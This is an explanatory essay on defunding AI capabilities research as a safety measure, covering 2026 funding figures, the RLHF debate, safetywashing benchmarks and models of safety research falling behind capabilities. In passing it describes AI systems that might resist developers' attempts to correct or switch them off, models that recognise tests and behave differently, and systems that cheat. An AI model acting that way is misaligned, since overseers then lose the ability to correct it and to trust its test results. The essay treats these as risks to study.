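# Defunding AI capabilities research as a safety measure, and what would justify one actor doing it alone

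## Capabilities research, safety research and who pays for them

Defunding AI capabilities research is a proposal for funders to withdraw or withhold money or computing power from work that makes AI systems more capable. It is meant to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by giving safety research time to catch up. Supporters and critics disagree most sharply about unilateral defunding, where a single foundation, government, investor or company acts whether or not others do.

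Capabilities research here means work that mainly makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research means work that mainly makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm at a given level of capability. Many projects do some of both, but the clear cases are enough to start from. Much of the capabilities research at issue happens at a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. The figures below mainly concern five American ones: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI arm of SpaceX.

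### How a model becomes more capable

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. The training program gives the function a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words in a full run. In a later stage, the program gives the model tasks, such as fixing faulty software, and strengthens whatever tendencies led to success.

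Computing power ("compute") limits how large the function can be and how much text it can process. Algorithms, meaning the design of the function and the rules for adjusting it, determine how much the model learns from each operation. Data determine what there is to learn, and staff make decisions about all three, mostly by running experiments. Developers can, to some extent, trade one of these inputs for another. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks through pruning, removing duplicates and carefully selecting data alone. Such work on data is one example of capabilities research.

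Compute is the input that money buys most directly. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls by a fairly constant proportion each time the compute behind it doubles, a pattern known as a scaling law. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic head Dario Amodei says that more than a decade of evidence supports these laws. Each further improvement of the same size therefore costs several times as much as the last. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, shows compute multiplying at OpenAI, whose capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

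Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the conversion from operations to dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a run achieves. A run of 10²⁵ operations, roughly the size of GPT-4's in 2023, would take about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation on chips with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $22 million. This utilisation and price are both within the ranges that Denain and Wu assume. Doubling utilisation would halve the cost. Work on utilisation is capabilities research, just like work that makes the model more capable, because the savings can go into a bigger run.

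Twenty-two million dollars is small compared with what developers spend, because the final run is only the last step. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about 10% went into the final runs behind its released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (text that one model generates to train another) and models that were never released. Such experiments are a second clear example of capabilities research. A team changes part of the design, trains small versions at several sizes, and checks whether the gain holds up as the size grows before risking a large run. Since so much of the money goes to finding out what works, a company that can learn this from others should spend less on experiments, which would raise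 the final runs' share of its spending. MiniMax's share fits that idea and Z.ai's does not, so these three companies provide little evidence either way.

### AI as a worker in AI research

Until recently, people did nearly all of the work around those experiments. A researcher with an idea had to write the code, launch the runs, debug the ones that crashed and interpret the results. A company with an extra billion dollars could buy chips fairly quickly, but finding and training people to use them took much longer.

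AI systems now do a good part of this work. According to Amodei, models could barely write one sensible line of code four years earlier, and now they write most of the code at the big AI companies. One researcher can therefore try more ideas in a week. These systems run on the same chips as the experiments, so spending on compute now pays for some of the research labour as well as the equipment. When the research succeeds, it produces a better model, which the company can use in the next round of research.

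Anthropic has made this loop central to its business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the prospectus the company filed for its planned stock market listing. He reads its core plan as "closing the loop", meaning having AI improve AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A prospectus is partly a sales document, so the stated ambition is better evidence of where the money will go than of how quickly AI will improve AI.

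The speed-up may be smaller than the saving in labour suggests. AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still needs chips and hours to run, and judging by Denain and Wu's figures, experiments take up a large part of research compute. Even a company with unlimited free programmers would soon be limited by a fixed number of chips. Still, revenue pays for compute, compute now supplies part of the workforce, and the same sum produces progress sooner than it would have in 2023.

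### What safety research does, and the fear behind it

Testing for dangerous abilities is a typical kind of safety research. Researchers build tasks that stand in for real harm, such as breaking into a computer network or planning the steps towards a biological weapon, and measure how much a model helps. They also check whether the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. In another kind of project, researchers remove material from the training data that would help someone build a weapon, train the model on what remains, and then try to restore the missing knowledge with a little extra training. If that takes almost no effort, the protection is weak. Neither project makes the model noticeably better at anything a customer would pay for.

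Proponents of defunding fear that developers will build systems that nobody can reliably correct or switch off. A system might resist its developers' attempts to change it if it had a goal they did not intend and was better than they are at planning and hacking. Proponents also fear misuse, where a system follows the instructions of a user who wants to attack a power grid or release a pathogen.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, shares these fears. He wants mandatory outside testing of powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He regards Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as proof that the risk to computer security is already here. He believes that biological risks may soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may come not long after. His company sells such models and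 would be subject to the rules he proposes, so he has interests on more than one side of the question.

The fear is an argument about timing because those who hold it believe safety methods lag behind the systems they are meant for. Some models can now recognise when they are being tested, so passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe than it once was. Developers also use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and how to check the overseers is an open research problem. If capabilities keep growing faster than the means of control, the gap will widen with every generation of models.

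### Where the money comes from in 2026

Published figures for AI spending run from about a billion dollars to about a trillion, depending on what they count. They also overlap. An investor buys shares in OpenAI, OpenAI uses the money to rent computers from Microsoft, and Microsoft spends it on a data centre full of Nvidia chips. The same dollar then appears in three sets of accounts, so adding the figures would badly overstate total spending.

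**Company revenue.** Anthropic took in $17 billion from July to September 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported from the company's amended filing in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its revenue in the same quarter a year earlier was $1.4 billion. OpenAI's revenue for July to September 2026 was $10 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. A good part of revenue goes into serving customers. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on inference (running finished models for users) in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Both kinds of compute have grown greatly since. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the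 third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The largest figure in Anthropic's filing is its spending commitments, which Nolan reports total about $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. These are promises to buy and lease over the coming years, for serving customers as well as research, so they do not belong in any total for 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments that the stated sum excludes.

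**Capital markets and debt.** Investors pay for whatever customers do not yet cover. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a minor site. SpaceX sold $75 billion of shares in June, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a vendor's page that cites the SpaceX prospectus. Companies may hold the money they raise for years before spending it. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has ever raised. OpenAI uses its investors' money much faster. Its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

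The big technology firms pay for most of their data centre construction from their own earnings, though less comfortably than before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts five firms' planned capital spending for 2026 at up to $828 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in, so borrowing and share sales are starting to cover the difference. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, gives a total of $720 billion to $740 billion for the four firms other than SpaceX.

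The headline figure for capital spending is a poor measure of what AI research costs, because it includes warehouses and office software and leaves out private companies and most of Asia. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) corrects for both problems, in part by subtracting what the big firms were already spending in 2022, and puts the total at about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. That total still covers infrastructure for all uses of AI, not just research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its own compute about evenly between research and serving users that year. If the other two did much the same, research at all three together used roughly a tenth to a seventh of the world's AI chips.

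**Government research budgets and subsidies.** Public research money is small beside these sums. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that federal agencies would spend $5 billion on promoting AI in science, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while overall federal research funding falls. The $5 billion covers research awards, datasets and facilities for using AI in other sciences, so it is not a total for federal AI research, and much of it will probably have little effect on how capable frontier models become. Subsidies are even harder to measure. Many are tax breaks for data centres, which are spread over many state and local budgets and are not recorded as research spending.

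**Philanthropy and safety research.** Foundations matter far more to safety research than to capabilities research. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates worldwide safety spending from all sources at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year. This wiki page warns that the answer depends heavily on how safety is defined, and it also cites a model that starts from about $500 million, so a billion dollars is best taken as an order of magnitude. The economist Charles Jones thinks the right amount is at least 1% of US economic output, or more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), but he includes everything that reduces AI risk, not just research.

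Philanthropic funding for AI safety may grow quickly. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a forum post, models a future flow of $6.84 billion a year to strictly defined safety work, none of which is current spending. The money would come from the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. Both sources depend on converting shares into spendable cash, which the model projects will happen rapidly in 2028.

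### Approximate shares by type of funder

No published figure isolates spending on capabilities research, but the numbers above allow a rough estimate. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. If half of that goes to research, as in 2025, its research compute will come to $25 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending comes to almost $40 billion a year. If about 60% of that goes to research, as in 2025, its research compute comes to about $24 billion a year. The two companies used 48% of the five frontier developers' compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates. If the other three spend in proportion, the five together spend about $100 billion a year on research compute.

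This estimate could easily be wrong by half in either direction. It leaves out salaries and all Chinese developers, it includes the compute that safety teams use, and the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are very uncertain. By this estimate, capabilities research gets something like 80 to 140 times as much money as safety research.

Dividing the $100 billion among funders requires a few more assumptions. Anthropic's revenue covered about 97% of its operating expenses in the third quarter, while OpenAI's covered a little under half. Google and Meta pay for their research mainly from advertising and other businesses. Because both spent more cash than they earned, the split below assigns a fifth of their research to lenders, investors and reserves. It assigns all of SpaceXAI's research to capital markets, because the proceeds of the June share sale nearly match SpaceX's capital spending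 for the year. For government, it counts the whole $5 billion pledge as one year's capabilities spending, which certainly overstates government's share.

| Type of funder | Latest figure | What the figure counts | Approximate share of capabilities research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, through company revenue | $17bn (Anthropic) and $10bn (OpenAI), third quarter of 2026 | All sales, including the cost of serving users | 65% |
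| Capital markets and lenders | $65bn (Anthropic), $122bn (OpenAI) and $75bn (SpaceX), raised in 2026 | Money received, much of it unspent | 30% |
| Government research budgets | $5bn (United States) | A pledge for AI in science, period unstated | 5% at most |
| Subsidies | No usable total | Mainly tax breaks for data centres | Not estimated |
| Philanthropy | Part of the $0.7bn–1.25bn a year for safety research | Safety spending from all sources | Under 1% |

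## What defunding means and which research it would hit

An actor defunds capabilities research when it stops giving that research money or computing power, or declines to give what it otherwise would have. This requires neither a new law nor anyone else's consent, so one actor can do it alone. Several other proposals have similar aims but work differently.

A pause stops an activity, such as training models above a certain size, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. It doesn't necessarily reduce funding, since a developer can pause a training run and keep its whole budget. Projects can also all continue after a funder halves their budget.

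Defunding leaves the research legal for anyone who finds another backer, whereas a legal ban makes it an offence. *Why a research ban?*, an online companion to a book against building superintelligence, calls for a ban on publishing more efficient AI algorithms. It predicts that the few people who carried on would get far less than today's academic funding, so a ban would also reduce funding. Its main example is a 2017 paper that described the algorithm that set off the boom in language models. Defunding is a weak tool against research of that kind, because such a paper can matter more than a year of costly experiments and may cost little to produce.

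Regulation sets conditions, such as the outside testing that Amodei wants, and a developer that meets them can spend as much as it likes. In a boycott, customers refuse to buy from a company, usually until it changes its conduct. Customers supply roughly two-thirds of the money for capabilities research, so a large enough boycott would reduce that funding. But because customers are paying for a service, the company decides whether to cut capabilities research, its safety teams or its building plans.

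Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A funder can do this by adding money for safety without cutting anything. Defunding contributes to it only if it affects dangerous research more than protective research, which a cut to all AI research might not do.

### Who could withdraw what

A foundation decides on grant applications project by project, so it can refuse one team's work on cheaper training and still pay another team at the same university to test models for dangerous abilities. But philanthropy provides under 1% of the money for capabilities research, so foundations can withhold only a small share of it.

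Investors have more money and less control over its use. When an investor sells shares on a stock exchange, another investor buys them, and the company's bank balance stays the same. An investor withholds money from the company only by refusing to lend to it or buy newly issued shares. A large sale can still hurt the company by lowering the share price, because it must then issue more shares to raise the same sum. Either way, the investor cannot defund capabilities research alone, because investment pays for the whole company, including its safety teams.

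Governments can cut research grants or end tax breaks for data centres. An agency that awards grants can choose among topics, much as a foundation does. Ending a tax break is less precise because it raises the cost of a data centre whether its chips are used to train new models or to answer customers' questions. In 2026 the United States is moving in the opposite direction. *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists* (Chow, 2026) reports that the White House wants to shift billions of dollars in research money towards AI to keep ahead of China.

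A frontier developer can spend less on its next model. It controls billions of dollars and knows what each of its teams does, so it can target cuts more precisely than any other actor with that much money.

### Hard cases

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 technical employees from its training and inference teams to safety projects. The delay alone is not defunding, because the chips meant for the run could be used during those weeks for experiments on the same model, leaving capabilities research with as much computing power as before. The transfer of staff does count, as long as Anthropic does not hire replacements, because their salaries now pay for safety research instead of capabilities research.

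In such cases, an actor defunds capabilities research if the research gets less from it than it otherwise would have, over a period long enough to include postponed spending. By that standard, a developer whose bill falls because chips have become cheaper has defunded nothing, since it buys the same computing power for less money. A tax on training runs or an export rule that keeps chips from a foreign company may reduce spending, but neither is defunding, because the government is not withdrawing anything it paid for.

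Grants to a developer's own safety team are harder to classify. If the developer would have paid for the team anyway, the grant frees the same sum for other uses, and some of it probably goes to capabilities research. Ending the grant would then cut some funding for capabilities research, even though the foundation records the grant as safety spending.

### Where the proposal comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, goes through the passage that introduces it almost line by line. Bostrom assumed that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, preventing it is probably impossible. People can, however, influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore recommended holding back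 dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. According to the EA Forum's encyclopaedia-style entry *Differential progress*, he proposed this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

Nielsen, who works at the Astera Institute, thinks the premise rules out bans too quickly. Locks make a house safer even though they will not stop a determined burglar. He also thinks public opposition plausibly stopped or long delayed some nuclear technologies without any direct ban, by making them too expensive to develop. If so, a technology's commercial potential depends partly on how people respond to it.

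Even if Bostrom's premise is true, it is a weaker objection to defunding than it first appears. He limited it to technologies that do not need rare materials or large factories. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres, and the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from one company, ASML, whose lead Nielsen thinks might take well over a decade to match. The premise is also compatible with the aim of defunding, which is delay. Money could still affect when a profitable technology arrives, even if every such technology arrives eventually.

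*Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* was posted on the discussion forum LessWrong around 2012, about ten years after Bostrom's paper. It argues that building a superintelligence that shares human values is difficult, and that any AI progress is harmful if it brings forward the date by which people must manage this without helping them do it. Researchers could not excuse themselves by saying that their own work would never produce anything dangerous. One commenter listed ways to use the argument, including taking it to funding agencies and policy makers, steering promising researchers into other careers, and hiring them to work in secret.

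Another commenter asked what counted as AI progress, and whether it included statistics, speech recognition or self-driving cars. The person who replied conceded that there was no natural place to draw the line and that the same reasoning would cover computer hardware. A funding agency that accepted the argument in 2012 would not have known which grants to refuse.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, made a much fuller case. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, counts three things as slowing down dangerous AI:

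- a general fall in the speed of AI progress, as would happen if general funding for AI declined
- a shift of effort from work that leads more directly to risky outcomes to other work
- a halt to whole categories of work until people can be confident that they are safe

This is broader than defunding capabilities research. A decline in general AI funding would qualify even if it took safety research down too.

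Many of the actions Grace lists involve money. People can decline to put millions of dollars into AI progress, and can try to persuade funders and hardware makers to stop as well. If persuasion fails, they can negotiate, offer payment or criticise in public. They can move investment from projects that produce large but poorly understood capabilities to projects that help explain those capabilities. They can also make computing power scarcer through regulation, trade policy or sellers' choices. The other actions, which have less to do with money, are publicising the danger, organising worried researchers, agreeing in advance when developers should stop a line of work, and publishing less. As an example of publishing less, Grace cites the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues, who arranged to keep nuclear research out of print in the 1940s so that it would not help Germany.

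Grace considers this kind of restraint quite ordinary. She thinks people have slowed valuable technologies for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Law and stigma seem to account for most of the slowing, so these cases are poor evidence that a single funder can do the same. Her example of penicillin is closer to defunding, because a lack of effort delayed the drug. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop it into a drug until 1939.

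### Training from human feedback

Any funder would face the question that the LessWrong commenters left open. In 2002, Bostrom himself listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hurrying, because it could help against the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today. He adds that well-informed people also disagree about brain–computer interfaces, and that each of them thinks the answer is obvious.

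The most openly debated AI technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several of a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict these judgements. Training then adjusts the first model towards answers that the second rates highly. The resulting model does more of what people want, which is a safety goal and also makes it a better product.

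Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 for safety reasons, a decision he defends in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He expected that the simplest workable safety methods would have people judge an AI system's behavior and train it on those judgments. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same machinery. Researchers also learn more about how a basic method fails by building it than by speculating about it.

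One objection is that useful models earn money, which brings dangerous systems closer. Christiano replies that the technique had little effect on revenue when he wrote, because imitation learning, in which a model trains on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. He adds that companies would have developed the technique anyway as its commercial value grew. More generally, he expects safety researchers to account for a small part of capabilities progress, because they are few and are not trying to speed it up. He also worries that avoiding the technique would have created an overhang, in which people underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly.

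In a footnote he added later, he guesses that his work on feedback and on early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Within a month, Conjecture, an AI safety company, responded with *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which disputes the claim that others would soon have done the same work. Conjecture argues that markets become efficient only when many well-informed people compete, and that before ChatGPT, few researchers were at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small group of hobbyists knew about the technique for a few years while it was little known,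 and developers started training models to use it only once it had spread. Conjecture adds that if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration, the accelerations would add up. It also wants a much higher burden of proof for such work, because people can already gain money and prestige by finding arguments in its favour.

Conjecture's other main argument is that a small gain early on an exponential curve has large effects later. This is true of the level of capability but not of the date at which dangerous systems arrive. Suppose capability grows exponentially and doubles every year. A one-off gain of 1% then brings every later level forward by the same interval:

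ln(1.01) ÷ ln(2) ≈ 0.014 years, or about five days

The gain moves the date by the same amount whether it comes in 2018 or 2025, unless an early gain also speeds up later growth, for example by attracting investment.

The comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* were mainly about investment. One commenter estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback. Christiano thought people were mainly reacting to a free, convenient chat window and to two years of progress they had not noticed. He expected a version trained on good example dialogues instead to have had a very similar effect. The commenter pointed to an early Microsoft chatbot, apparently trained without human feedback, that behaved too badly to be a viable product.

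Their estimates were closer than their tone suggested. The commenter put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would increase it by 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that a lasting increase of that size would bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks. The commenter thought this money would have three to five times the effect of ordinary AI investment, which would make the range three to ten weeks. These are guesses by people with a stake in the answer, but they suggest that an influential safety technique moved the date by days or weeks, and probably not by years.

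Another commenter objected that if companies would have developed the technique anyway, Christiano's work must have been neutral for safety too. Christiano answered that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters. That is right, but it applies to harm as much as to benefit. He still has to show that earlier safety lessons were worth more than the lost days, and he offers reasons for this but no estimate.

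The same reasoning applies to defunding. If others would soon have developed training with human feedback, a funder who refused to pay for it in 2017 would have gained very little time. Anyone who excuses capabilities work because it was coming anyway cannot consistently expect a small cut to similar work to cause much delay. Likewise, if Conjecture considers small accelerations serious, it cannot consistently dismiss small cuts as pointless.

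### Safety benchmarks that track capabilities

A funder might hope to avoid such arguments by counting a project as safety research if it improves a model's score on a safety test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety tests measure anything apart from general ability.

They took 27 base models and 26 chat models and collected their scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put all the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. Each model's capabilities score is its total on that combination:

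capabilities score of model *i* = Σⱼ (score of model *i* on test *j* × weight of test *j*)

For the chat models, this number captured 70.8% of the variation across all the tests. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse. For comparison, ordinary capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. The researchers counted correlations below 40% as low.

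| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions about people | 33.2% |
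| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A developer could raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Scores on sycophancy and weapons knowledge got worse as models became more capable. Sorting the benchmarks by researchers' arguments for them would not have worked, because the arguments were equally plausible for tests with high and low correlations with capability.

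These correlations describe benchmarks, but a funder has to judge projects. If a team keeps the model fixed and raises its TruthfulQA score with a new technique, it may well have made the model more truthful without making it more capable. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can hold the model constant in this way, but say the norm of doing so has been weak in practice. They also note that researchers have an incentive to describe capabilities work as safety work in grant applications. Defunding would strengthen that incentive, because work labelled as capabilities research would be harder to fund.

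GPQA shows how evaluation work can serve capabilities research. Its makers wrote questions so hard that a web search would not help much, hoping researchers would use them to study how people can get truthful answers from AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues found that methods built around such datasets tended to be ordinary ways of raising scores on mathematics and question answering. Two years later, in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used GPQA as one of two measures of general knowledge to check whether safety tests measured anything else. It is unclear how much the questions sped up capabilities research, but a foundation that had paid for them as safety research would also have given developers a target for capabilities work.

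More recent results are mixed. Wang and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model whether the record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a 71% correlation with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation fell to 16% when the researchers counted only how often a model correctly passed harmless records. Whether R-Judge appears to measure capability therefore depends on how the answers are scored. Under the benchmark's official scoring, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

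Other work from 2026 gives less reason to think that models become safer simply by becoming more capable. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models apply human rights to people's actual situations, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several benchmarks on which more capable models were easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own, though it calls the evidence preliminary. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. These results suggest that some safety research is distinct enough from capabilities research for a funder to protect it from a cut.

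Finding it still takes judgement about each project. Funders can ask whether a larger model would have achieved the same result without the work. They can also ask who will use the result, though they may struggle to find out. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), an interview study with people who build safety benchmarks, found that many did not know whether or how others were using their benchmarks.

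The problem matters most for foundations, which pay for much of the disputed work. It matters less for investors and developers, because most of the money at stake goes into experiments and training runs plainly meant to make models more capable or cheaper.

### The argument in numbered premises

The case for one actor to defund capabilities research, whatever others do, usually rests on four premises:

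1. Slower capabilities progress lowers the risk of catastrophe.
2. Other funders do not replace the withdrawn money, or replace only part of it.
3. The change in who leads does not cancel the gain. If a careful developer slows down and a careless one takes its place, risk could rise even though progress is slower.
4. Nothing else that the actor could do would lower risk more for the same cost.

If all four premises are true, an actor that wants to lower the risk should defund, alone if necessary. Premises 2 and 3 are harder to satisfy when one actor cuts alone. If every funder cut by the same proportion, nobody would be left to replace the money, and the order of the leading developers would probably change little.

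For a small cut, a simple formula shows how the premises fit together:

reduction in risk = *b* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *M* − *K*

*M* is the money withdrawn, and *r*, the replacement rate, is the share of it that other funders make up. *d* is the delay per dollar of lost funding, and *b* is the reduction in risk per day of delay. *K*, the composition effect, is the change in risk from a change in who leads, and it is positive when the new leaders are more dangerous. Premise 1 is that *b* is above zero, and premise 2 is that *r* is below one. Premise 3 is that the whole right-hand side is positive, and premise 4 is that no alternative of equal cost gives a larger figure.

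Suppose an actor withholds $1 billion for a year from the roughly $100 billion that the five frontier developers spend on research compute, and others replace 90% of it. Spending falls by 0.1%. If progress is proportional to spending, a year's worth of progress takes about nine hours longer. If others replace none of the money, the delay is about three and a half days.

Defunding may be worthwhile even if the delay is short, because the actor may give up little. It keeps its billion dollars and loses only what the money would have brought, such as a financial return, useful research or a say in how a developer behaves. A foundation that turns down a grant application may lose very little, but a developer that shrinks its next model may lose its customers.

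Two other arguments lead to the same conclusion. One is that the actor's withdrawal could persuade other funders to withdraw too. The replacement rate would then be negative, and the total cut would be larger than the actor's own. This would make premises 2, 3 and 4 easier to defend, but only with evidence that the actor's example would persuade the others. Premise 1 would need the same support as before.

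The other way to justify defunding alone is to argue that paying for research that could kill a great many people is morally wrong, even if someone else will pay when the actor refuses. This argument doesn't depend on how much defunding would delay the research or how much of the money others would replace. But anyone making it must explain why a funder shares responsibility for harm that would have happened anyway, and how likely the harm must be before funding the research becomes wrong.

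## Whether slower capabilities progress lowers the risk

Defunding makes sense only if slower progress would make AI safer. To consider this question alone, suppose someone could slow capabilities research everywhere by a chosen amount without changing who leads. Whether withdrawing money would achieve this is a separate question.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, gives the basic argument for slowing down in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Someone has to work out how to control each new generation of AI before developers build it, and that research takes time. If new generations keep arriving before that work is finished, control eventually fails. AI systems can do much of the safety research faster than people can, but they need time too. Carlsmith thinks critics of restraint often fail to answer this argument.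 If they admit that humanity might survive some situations only by slowing down, refusing ever to slow down means accepting extinction in those situations.

### Time at each level of capability

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the argument more exact in *Against racing to AGI*. They oppose racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They borrow a simple model from Carlsmith, in which an actor's capability frontier is the highest level of capability it has developed or deployed so far, and its safety range is the highest level it can develop or deploy safely. The actor is safe as long as its safety range is above its frontier. Capabilities research raises the frontier, and safety research raises the safety range.

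Now suppose that racing doubles the speed of capabilities research. Each generation of AI is then current for half as long, so researchers have half as long to study it and to use it as an assistant:

safety progress at a level = safety progress per month at that level × months spent at that level

If capabilities research spends half as many months at each capability level, safety research makes half as much progress at each level, and half as much in total by the time any given level arrives. Slower capabilities progress increases both amounts.

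In a made-up example, the safety range starts 8 points above the frontier and rises by 6 points a year. If the frontier rises by 10 points a year, it overtakes the safety range after two years, at 20 points above its own starting level. If it rises by 20 points a year, it does so after about seven months, at about 11 points. If it rises by 8, it does so after four years, at 32 points. If it rises by 6 or less, it never does. A modest slowdown can therefore matter a great deal when the two speeds are close, but very little when the frontier is rising much faster than the safety range.

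The model depends on the assumption that researchers need time to learn safety lessons from each new AI system. If they learned everything they could on the day a system arrived, faster progress would just bring the same lessons sooner. They can learn some things that quickly, since a single test can show that a system cheats. But finding out why it cheats and training it to stop take longer, so the assumption seems mostly right.

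Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also assume that resources for safety research stay fixed. A boom that doubled the speed of capabilities research might also double the number of safety researchers, and the two effects could cancel out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead expect safety research to fall behind, because fierce competition encourages companies to assign both people and AI systems to capabilities work. The assumption also matters for defunding, because a cut that shrinks safety teams along with everything else gives safety researchers more time but reduces their number.

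Faster AI progress does little to speed up some of the necessary work, so a slowdown helps with that work even if technical safety research gains nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of an agreement between China and the United States that would remove the incentive for the country losing the AI race to start a war before the winner's AI is ready. Legislatures also need time to debate, and institutions need time to adapt.

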